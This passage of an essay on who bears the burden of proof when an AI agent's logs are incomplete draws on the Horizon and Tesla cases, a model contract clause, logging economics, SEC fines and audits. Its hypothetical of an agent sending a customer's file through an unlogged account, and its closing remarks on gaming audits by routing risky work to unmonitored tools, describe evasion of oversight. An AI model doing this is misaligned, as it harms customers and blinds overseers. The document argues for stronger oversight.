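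English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence of a fault, which favours the party with the computer. A 1984 statute made prosecutors show that a computer was operating properly before they could use its records. Parliament repealed this requirement in 1999, after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, said it thought the requirement had become impractical.

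That same year, the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches. Independent subpostmasters ran many of these branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded that they repay it and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon.

The subpostmasters said the shortfalls were false. But the presumption meant they had to point to a fault in Horizon, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of known faults. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, asked repeatedly for more Horizon data before her 2010 trial. A jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

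In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, and an Act of Parliament quashed hundreds more in May 2024.

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how to change the presumption in criminal cases. It wanted the change to cover evidence that software generates, but not everyday material such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. An agent's log is hard to classify this way. The harness records each tool call much as a camera records a scene, but some entries may contain the model's own summary of what it did, which is closer to the software-generated evidence the Ministry wanted to cover.

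The wage rule in *Mt. Clemens* puts the risk of bad records on the party that had to keep them. In the Horizon cases, the English presumption did the opposite, putting the risk on people who had no control over the records and limited access to them. The consequences were far worse than an inflated wage award, because these were criminal cases and prosecutors used the records as evidence of guilt.

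In a dispute over an incomplete log, the English presumption would help the operator less than the operator might hope. A harness that nobody configured to log the messaging account would have no entry for it even when working properly, so a court that presumes the log is accurate still has no reason to presume that the agent sent no messages.

### The missing crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

A recent American case shows how much a dispute over missing data can matter even when the burden of proof doesn't shift. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system. He looked away to find a dropped phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

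Tesla's cars compile a "snapshot" of what their systems detected before a crash and send it to the company. Starting in May 2023, Benavides's family and Angulo asked for this data. Tesla searched its servers by the identification numbers of the car's computer and the trip, found nothing, and said that the car had never sent the snapshot. The US District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) records that Tesla had the snapshot all along.

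The proof came from the car's computers, which the family's lawyers obtained from the Florida Highway Patrol in 2024. Thadani and Siddiqui reported in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that a hacker working for the lawyers examined a copy of one computer's contents. Within minutes he found the crash data snapshot, which the car had marked for deletion, and confirmation that Tesla had received it moments after the crash.

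The families asked Judge Beth Bloom to enter judgment against Tesla or to treat the car as defective without further proof. She refused in April 2025. An Autopilot engineer had testified, according to Thadani and Siddiqui, that someone at Tesla probably acted to delete a copy from its database. But Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld or destroyed data on purpose. The families also had everything they needed three months before the trial. She ordered Tesla to pay the costs its negligence had caused the families.

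Bloom relied on Rule 37(b), which covers parties that disobey court orders about evidence. Rule 37(e) would not have applied, because the families had recovered the data. If the car's copy had also disappeared and Tesla's servers had not held another, the families would have been in a much weaker position. Rule 37(e) would then have ruled out any presumption about what the data contained, given the same finding that Tesla had not acted deliberately.

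The new European directive might have treated Tesla more harshly. It presumes that a product is defective when the defendant fails to disclose evidence. This rule does not mention intent, so a careless search could apparently trigger it. Tesla could then have tried to prove that the car was safe, or argued that the presumption should end once the families had the data.

In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and McGee 67 percent. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

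It is hard to tell how much the missing data contributed to this. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) mentions suggestions at the trial that Tesla had deleted the data. A person familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute had probably had a "significant impact on the verdict". But two vehicle-data specialists interviewed for Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025) instead attributed the size of the award to Tesla's failure to keep drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads and its weak monitoring of drivers.

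The recovered data did not settle who was at fault. A video made from it showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and later a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 miles per hour, a car covers those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. The families said the car should have warned McGee. Tesla's lawyer said McGee had time to react if he had been watching the road, and called the data "an amazingly helpful piece of information". Each side thought the same record supported its case. This suggests that a court should be slow to presume that a missing record would have hurt the company that failed to produce it.

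Tesla asked for a new trial, arguing among other things that the evidence about the data had unfairly prejudiced the jury. In February 2026, Bloom refused to set aside the verdict, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) listed the case as pending there in August.

Much of the outside support for Tesla concerns the punitive damages. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for limits on such awards, argues that the court should allow none in this case, or at most an amount equal to the compensatory damages. Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the whole judgment or, failing that, to cut the punitive award to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The punitive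 award would then be about $128 million.

### Answering with an independent record

An operator's best answer is usually a record that the agent and its harness could not have changed. If the customer says the agent sent the file through the messaging account, the broker can ask the messaging company for that account's activity log. A log showing no messages between 14:02 and 14:09 would be strong evidence that the agent did not send it, provided the log also covers deleted messages.

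The broker's own network records would be weaker evidence. They might show that no large file left the building during those minutes, but the agent may have run on a cloud provider's computers and never used the office network. The broker should test the network monitor with a dummy file before relying on its records.

The customer could respond that the agent might have used some other account. A court should limit such objections, because no operator can rule out every channel. A fair rule would make the broker answer for each channel that the agent had the means to use and that the broker had a duty to log. If the customer suspects any other channel, the customer should have to produce some evidence of it.

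If the agent's log has no entry for a required approval, the manager's own records may be enough. A calendar entry, an email reply or a login at the right time could show that the manager approved the message. But these records prove only what they contain. ComplexDiscovery gives the example of a system that logs who approved an action but not how long they looked at it. The operator can prove that somebody clicked "approve", but if the rule requires a genuine review, the operator also needs evidence that the manager had time to read the document.

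*Benavides* shows how a search for such records can fail. Tesla looked in two indexes and concluded that the data had never arrived, but a confirmation of receipt was on a chip in police storage. An operator should check other systems' records of what they sent it before telling a court that it has no record. If the claimant later finds the record, the operator will lose credibility as well as the argument.

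### Answering with a better estimate

When the dispute is about the amount, an operator rarely has to produce an exact figure. It can keep the claimant's method and correct one input. For the October files, the broker accepted the rate of four files a day but argued that the agent had run on 10 days instead of 17.

The correction has to explain the harm the claimant has already proved. If the AI provider's bills show no activity on one of the five days when the mail gateway recorded files leaving, either the bills are incomplete or something other than the agent sent those files. The broker has to find out which before it asks a judge to rely on the bills for the other 17 days.

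An operator can also show that the estimate wrongly includes certain people, as General Motors Acceptance did for ten employees in *Brennan*. A broker could do the same for customers whose files the agent had no permission to open. This reduces the damages, but the operator still has to pay the remaining customers, so it should keep looking for a stronger defence.

Attacking the sample is cheaper but riskier. Tyson Foods criticised the workers' averages without offering a rival study, and the jury awarded less than half of what the workers' expert had calculated. But the company had given the jury no figure of its own to adopt, and under a rule like New York's, criticism alone would not have met the employer's burden.

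### Answering with another cause

The broker's third option is to show that somebody else caused the harm. Here, it matters which explanations lie inside the broker's organisation and which lie outside it. Suppose the evidence suggests these probabilities for the source of the leaked income statement:

| Possible source | Probability |
|---|---|
| The broker's agent | 30% |
| One of the broker's employees | 25% |
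| The customer's accountant | 35% |
| Somebody else | 10% |

The accountant is the most likely single source, but there is a 55 percent chance that the leak came from the broker's business, which makes it more likely than not. If the broker promised to keep the file confidential, it broke that promise no matter which of its people or programs sent the file, so blaming an employee would not help it.

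The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies recommended a similar way of grouping causes. In its example, a retailer's delivery robot injures a pedestrian. The robot may have been defective, the retailer may have missed an update, or an employee may have overloaded the robot. A hacker or teenagers may also have interfered with it. If the causes within the retailer's control are together significantly more likely than the others, the retailer should have to prove that none of them caused the injury.

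Grouping causes works badly against a provider that supplied only the agent. The provider is not responsible for the broker's employees, so only the 30 percent counts against it. A customer who sues both companies may win against the broker and lose against the provider on the same evidence.

To defeat the claim completely, a rival cause must also replace the agent's act rather than contribute alongside it. In *Benavides*, the jury blamed the driver for two-thirds of the harm, and Tesla still had to pay for the rest. The European directive is stricter with manufacturers. If a defect and another person's act together cause the damage, the manufacturer's liability to the injured person is not reduced, although the manufacturer may be able to recover part of the money from that person.

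An email from the accountant sending the lender the income statement at noon would therefore be an excellent defence for the broker. Evidence that the accountant was generally careless would raise the 35 percent a little, and the customer could respond by asking how careful the broker had been with its passwords.

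## Writing the rule into contracts, regulation and internal oversight

The broker and its customer could have avoided much of their dispute by agreeing in advance who loses if a required log entry is missing. American courts generally enforce agreements about who has to prove what. EU consumer law is more protective. A business may accept a heavier burden than the law gives it, but a term that shifts its own burden onto a consumer may be unfair, and an unfair term does not bind the consumer.

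### A model clause

The broker's customer agreement could include these terms:

1. The broker will record every message, file transfer and payment that its agent sends outside the company, from any account. Each record will contain the time, the account, the recipient, the hash of any attachment, the person or agent that requested the action, and any approval that company policy requires.
2. A gateway that neither the agent nor its harness can alter will keep a second record of the same actions. The broker will not give the agent access to any account that the gateway does not cover.
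3. Clause 4 applies once the customer proves that a record required by clause 1 or 2 is missing. It makes no difference whether the broker lost the record or never made it.
4. Unless the broker proves otherwise, it accepts that:
   - its agent sent the customer's file, if other evidence shows that the agent had the file and a way to send it, and that an outsider obtained the file afterwards
   - nobody approved an action, if the agent took the action and the approval record is missing
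   - the customer's fair estimate is correct, if the agent wrongly sent some files and only their number is in doubt.
5. To prove otherwise, the broker must show that its account is more likely than not. It has to answer only for accounts that the agent could use.
6. Damages that depend on clause 4 will not exceed $1 million per dispute. The customer may recover more by proving the claim without clause 4. Clause 4 does not apply to punitive damages.
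7. The broker will keep both records for two years, or until the end of any dispute that begins in that time, and then delete them. It will give customers the entries about their own files within 14 days of a request.

The third presumption in clause 4 is the stronger form of the wage rule from *Mt. Clemens*, and the second resembles California's rule on meal breaks. The first goes further than the other two because it presumes the harmful act itself, so it requires evidence from outside the gap in the logs.

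The mortgage customer could meet that requirement, because the agent had opened the income statement and could use the unlogged messaging account, and the rival lender had a copy by evening. The broker would then need the messaging company's activity log, or proof that the accountant sent the file. Without either, the broker would have to pay, even if the accountant had made the mistake. The broker could have avoided that risk by keeping the password from the agent, as clause 2 required. The clause does not cover a customer who merely worries that a file may have leaked.

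The fields in clause 1 must be chosen carefully, because a record can attribute an action to the wrong party. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that delegates a task to a second agent, which then calls an outside service and receives sensitive data. If the log records only the second agent's call, nobody can trace the task back to the first. Some promises require more fields. For example, if the broker promises that a manager can stop any transfer, Janssen's analysis implies that the log must record who had the authority to intervene and how much time they had.

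Approvals can be required for batches of actions instead of for each email. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* recommends that a person approve a defined batch through a separate authorization server. People who confirm every action one at a time may start approving without reading.

The broker's contract with its vendor should include a matching clause that requires the vendor to hand over logs in time and to reimburse the broker if the vendor's harness caused the gap. The customer then has to deal with only one company.

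A regulation could contain the same elements and also protect people who have no contract with the operator, such as a stranger whose medical certificate an agent emails to the wrong address. In the United States, an agency would usually need a statute to shift the burden of persuasion. A regulation should also list the actions operators must record and give them time to prepare, so that nobody loses a case over a missing entry that no rule required at the time.

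### Privacy and excessive logging

The clause makes the broker keep records about its customers, its staff and anyone else who receives its emails. European data protection law lets organisations keep only the personal records that a specific purpose requires, and only for as long as it requires them. An operator that fears losing every dispute over a gap in its logs may be tempted to log everything anyway. Chappidi and colleagues warn that organisations may collect widely and narrow their records later, which can conflict with those limits.

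Clause 4 reduces the temptation because it applies only to the listed records, so the broker gains no protection under it by recording anything else. The clause also requires an attachment's hash, so the gateway need not store another copy of the customer's income statement. If the lender's copy produces the same hash, the files are identical. A mismatch proves less, because a scanned or resaved copy has a different hash even if every figure is the same.

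Deleting too much can hurt the people whom privacy rules protect. Chappidi and colleagues mention a police face recognition system whose fairness was harder to assess because images of people it did not recognise were deleted. A retention period should therefore be long enough for an affected person to discover the harm and complain. Two years is a guess for mortgages, and other uses will need a different period.

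Employees also have reasons to object to record-keeping. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems, and 47 percent said their organisations used the records to monitor or improve staff performance. Twenty-three said that employees had resisted or evaded record-keeping. One described people who changed large amounts of data to meet their performance targets and reversed the changes after the audit. The researchers recruited respondents through an online platform, so the percentages are only a rough guide to other workplaces. Still, a manager who expects approval records to count in an appraisal has a reason to give approvals by phone. The broker could reduce this problem by promising staff that it will use the records only for disputes, audits and security.

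More logging may also do little to help the people who later read the logs. Janssen predicts diminishing benefits from adding more entries of the same kind, and large logs cost money to store and search. Chappidi and colleagues cite mobile apps that generated gigabytes of audit data within minutes.

### Evidential damage

Legal scholars have also argued for shifting the burden of proof on grounds that don't depend on wage law. In *Tort Liability under Uncertainty* (2001), Ariel Porat and Alex Stein argue that wrongfully leaving a victim unable to prove a case is a separate kind of harm, which they call evidential damage.

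The Supreme Court of Canada's *Cook v. Lewis* (1951) illustrates the idea. Two hunters fired at about the same time, and shot from one of their guns hit Lewis, but the jury could not decide whose. Justice Rand reasoned that a careless hunter in this position had also damaged the victim's ability to prove who was responsible, which justified making the hunter clear himself.

Porat and Stein propose two remedies. A court could shift the burden of persuasion to the person who caused the uncertainty, or it could order that person to pay for the evidential damage itself, in proportion to the chance that they caused the original harm. Suppose a customer lost $20,000 and there is a 30 percent chance that the agent leaked the file. A provider that wrongfully failed to build in logging would pay $6,000 under the proportional remedy and probably the full $20,000 under a shifted burden. The proportional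 remedy seems fairer to the provider, but it requires a judge to estimate the chance that the agent leaked the file, which is very hard without the log.

Both remedies apply only if the operator has committed a wrong. An operator that met every logging duty has not caused evidential damage, even if its log does not settle the dispute.

Economists start from the cost of evidence. Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier's *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* (1997) analyses how the choice of who bears the burden affects what the two sides spend on proof. Which side can produce the evidence more cheaply matters, and so does how often that side would have to produce it. The first factor favours putting the burden on operators, because a customer cannot create an agent's log. The second weakens that case, because every operator has to pay for logging even though few will face a dispute in a given year.

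### What an operator gains by keeping no log

Some assumed figures show how the burden of proof affects the decision to log. Suppose that logging an agent's actions costs an operator $40,000 a year, and that the operator has a 5 percent chance each year of facing a $2 million dispute. If it is at fault, it loses 10 percent of such disputes without logs and 60 percent with them, because the logs often prove what its agent did. Its expected yearly costs are:

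```
without logs:            5% x $2,000,000 x 10% =  $10,000
with logs:     $40,000 + 5% x $2,000,000 x 60% = $100,000
```

Logging would cost this operator an extra $90,000 a year, more than half of it from giving its opponents better evidence.

Suppose the burden of proof shifts to the operator, and operators without logs then lose 90 percent of disputes, while operators that have logs and are not at fault lose only 5 percent. The 90 percent rate applies whether or not the operator is at fault, because a court cannot tell without logs.

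| | No logs, ordinary burden | No logs, shifted burden | With logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator at fault | $10,000 | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| Operator not at fault | $10,000 | $90,000 | $45,000 |

Under the ordinary burden of proof, neither operator has a financial reason to log. Once the burden shifts, the operator that is not at fault saves $45,000 a year by logging, but the operator at fault still saves $10,000 by not logging.

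The lack of a log then becomes evidence of fault, because innocent operators have a good reason to keep one. Economists have long studied a similar effect in markets, where buyers assume the worst about a seller who could prove a product's quality but declines to. The inference is weaker in practice, because a software error or a lack of money may leave an innocent operator without a log.

Courts that draw this inference might rule against operators without logs even more often. But even if this operator lost every dispute, going without logs would cost it $100,000, the same as logging. Shifting the burden of proof therefore can't make logging cheaper for this operator than going without, so a separate penalty for failing to log is needed.

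The example is harsher than reality in one respect, because operators usually decide whether to keep logs before they know whether they will be at fault. With the burden shifted, logging is cheaper than not logging for any operator that puts its chance of being at fault in a future dispute below about 82 percent. Most operators surely put it lower than that. The separate penalty matters mainly for the few that already know their agent breaks the rules.

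Shifting the burden also gives an operator a financial reason to keep even a damaging log after an incident. Under the ordinary burden, an operator at fault in a $2 million dispute can cut its expected loss from $1.2 million to $200,000 by secretly erasing its log, if it escapes any sanction. With the burden shifted, erasing the log raises the expected loss to $1.8 million.

### The cap, small operators and weak claims

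A cap protects operators from ruin, but a low one removes the incentive to log. Suppose a claimant facing an operator without logs has a 10 percent chance of winning the full $2 million by ordinary proof, and the presumption adds an 80 percent chance of winning the capped amount. An innocent operator will then log only if the cap is above $875,000, so the model clause sets it at $1 million. A contract for smaller disputes could use a smaller cap, calculated the same way.

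The cap also helps operators that are at fault. With a $1 million limit, such an operator pays an expected $50,000 a year without logs and $100,000 with them, so the separate penalty would have to cost it more than $50,000 a year on average to make keeping logs worthwhile. Without a cap, the threshold would be $10,000.

Small operators have a stronger objection. If the dispute were worth $200,000 and everything else stayed the same, an innocent operator under the shifted burden would pay $9,000 a year without logs and $40,500 with them, so it would sensibly keep no logs. The rule would raise its costs by $8,000 a year without producing any logs. Logging would be worthwhile for this operator only if it cost less than $8,500 a year.

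The rule should therefore require less of small operators. A regulation could limit their logging duty to actions that can do serious harm, and let them rely on records that a bank or email company already keeps. It could also require providers to build logging into the agents they sell, which spreads the cost over many customers. Recording need not be slow, since a system that Nian and colleagues tested added only milliseconds per call. Storing, protecting and searching the records would probably cost more than making them.

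The figures also show why operators should not have to build expensive logs for lawsuits alone. At a 5 percent yearly chance of a dispute, operators together spend $800,000 on logging for each $2 million dispute. But logs have other uses, so only part of the $40,000 is a cost of resolving disputes. In the survey by Chappidi and colleagues, 74 percent said their organisations kept records to monitor or improve a system's performance, and 65 percent said they did so to check that it worked or to find faults.

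Shifting the burden of proof will probably attract more claims, including weak ones. If the yearly chance of a dispute doubled to 10 percent, an innocent operator without logs would pay $180,000 a year, while one with logs would pay $50,000. Good records offer considerable protection against weak claims, but they do not help an operator whose otherwise reliable log lost one entry.

A safe harbour could protect that operator. It might apply if the operator regularly sent test messages through each account, compared its two records every week, and promptly told customers about any gap it found. A claimant who pointed to an isolated missing entry would then still bear the ordinary burden of proof.

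### Fines for missing messages

American financial regulators have already imposed large fines on securities firms for failing to keep messages, though these were written by people rather than AI agents. Many employees had discussed business on WhatsApp or by private text message, where their firms could not archive the messages as the rules require. The regulators did not have to prove what the missing messages said.

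The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought 95 such actions from fiscal year 2022 onwards and imposed $2.3 billion in penalties, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, had imposed another $1.237 billion on 27 institutions by 2024 (CFTC, 2024). These penalties total about $3.5 billion, while Compliance Week's *Table* puts the total at nearly $3.6 billion.

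The penalties have since fallen sharply. Banking Dive reports that JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and three other banks each paid $200 million, split between the two regulators. In September 2025, SMBC Capital Markets, Bank of New York Mellon and units of Banco Santander agreed to pay the CFTC $500,000 each over similar allegations, according to Claims Journal (2025). The agency said the amounts reflected the firms' exemplary cooperation.

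The SEC has also criticised its own campaign. In the April 2026 statement reproduced by CLS Blue Sky Blog, it said the cases had identified no direct harm to investors and had misused the agency's resources. The chief executive of the Investment Company Institute, a fund industry group, called the penalties "vastly disproportionate" in *SEC Should Adapt Off-Channel Communications Rules for 21st Century* (2026). In November, the SEC (2026) emphasised fraud and harm to investors when it announced its results for the year to September 2026.

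The duty to keep messages remains in force. A federal court refused to dismiss the SEC's off-channel claims against the firm Arete Wealth, observing that "as of now, the rules say what they say", according to Milbank's *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss*. The SEC has also refused to reopen old settlements for firms that wanted the easier terms it gave in later settlements (Holland & Knight, 2025).

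The SEC's record-keeping rules may change. Reed Smith's *SEC signals modernization of off-channel communications, e-delivery rules* reports that the SEC's chairman told a House committee that the agency was reviewing what it expects firms to keep. According to ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026), the agency planned to propose changes in October that would clarify or remove the test for which messages count as business. It does not appear to have done so by early December. SIFMA, a securities industry group, asks in *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules* for clearer limits on what firms must keep and for safe harbours for those that comply.

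The SEC's criticism partly applies to agent logs, because a fine for a missing entry can punish an operator whose agent harmed nobody. But when a message is missing, a regulator often cannot tell whether it did harm. A better response to the criticism is to base the fine on how much the operator saved and how likely it was to escape detection. In the example without a cap, the operator at fault saved $10,000 a year. If a regulator finds one in twenty missing logs each year, a fine of just over $200,000 makes logging cheaper than not logging. In the example with the $1 million cap on damages, the fine would have to exceed $1 million.

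A regulator could adjust the fine using factors like those that Sanjay Wadhwa, then a senior SEC enforcement official, described for the off-channel cases. Carlton Fields' *SEC Penalties for Off-Channel Communications* reports that self-reporting mattered most, and that the SEC also considered cooperation, firm size, the number of people and messages involved, the firm's efforts to comply, and earlier orders. Credit for self-reporting would suit agent logs well, because an operator that compares its records every week will usually discover a gap long before a customer does. Publishing the scale in advance would avoid complaints like those from the firms that settled early.

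The fine should go to the state. If claimants received it, they would have a reason to search for gaps that had done them no harm. A fine would also work poorly in a private contract, because American courts generally refuse to enforce terms meant to punish. The contract could instead let the broker's customers leave without paying a fee if the broker fails to keep its records.

### Criminal charges and punitive damages

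In an American criminal trial, the prosecution must prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt. The Supreme Court held in *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979) that a jury instruction may not shift that burden to the defendant through a presumption about intent. A legislature therefore could not make an executive guilty of theft by requiring the jury to presume that an agent's missing log entry would have recorded one. The prosecutor could still ask the jury to consider the gap alongside other evidence. A legislature could also make it an offence to switch off a required log deliberately, and the prosecutor would then have to prove that someone did so.

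Clause 6 excludes punitive damages from the presumption. These damages punish especially bad conduct, and presuming that the agent sent a file does not establish what anyone at the company knew or intended. If emails show that a manager turned off logging to hide the agent's behaviour, the customer can use those emails to seek punitive damages without the presumption.

### Audits and developers' own oversight

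Most decisions about agents never reach a court. A developer has to decide whether an agent is ready to work without supervision, and an auditor may have to decide whether to endorse a company's claims about one. Both can adopt the simple rule of giving no credit for unrecorded activity.

Suppose an agent sent 1,000 external emails that each required a manager's approval. Records show that 935 were approved and 5 were not. The approval records for the other 60 are lost. The company might leave out those 60 and report 99.5 percent compliance. An auditor who gives no credit for missing records would confirm only 93.5 percent. If the company requires 98 percent before it lets the agent send emails without approval, the agent has not yet qualified.

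The auditor should not report 65 violations, because managers may have approved all 60 emails with missing records. But a developer can withhold a permission without accusing anyone, and a mistake usually causes only some delay, so a strict rule is much easier to justify here than in a lawsuit.

The auditor and the company should agree on the rule before anyone opens the records. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* adapts the international standard for assurance work, under which an auditor checks before accepting a job whether the criteria are suitable and the necessary evidence is obtainable. If the only evidence is a log that the agent's own harness writes, the auditor can decline to assess a claim that every action complied, or ask the company to make a narrower one.

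An agent's configuration is a poor substitute for records of what it did. A company may show that the configuration includes an approval step, but this doesn't prove that anyone approved a particular email in March. The configuration does help the auditor decide what to look for. If the agent has permission to email any domain, the auditor needs records that cover emails to every domain.

Developers should be equally cautious about a single score for a monitoring tool. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* examines a test of tools that flag agents with more access than their tasks require. One set of rules scored 0.654 overall on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, while flagging every agent scored 0.601. The rules' scores ranged from 0.411 to 0.961 across six data sources, and on two they were slightly worse than flagging every agent. A tool with a good average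 could therefore perform poorly on the kind of agent a developer plans to release.

The same caution applies inside the largest AI companies. In October 2026, outside testers reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents. OpenAI says it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

A developer can apply the no-credit rule to each kind of activity separately. If it monitored an agent's coding work but not its use of email, a clean coding record is a reason to allow more coding but not more email. This avoids holding back a whole project because of one missing log. It also gives a team that wants wider permissions a direct reason to repair the relevant logging.

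Some teams will try to appear compliant, perhaps by logging only easy tasks or moving risky work to a tool that the audit does not cover. The developer can check for this by comparing the agent's log with its computing costs and with records from the services it uses. If the developer finds that a record is missing, the team can start keeping it before the next audit.
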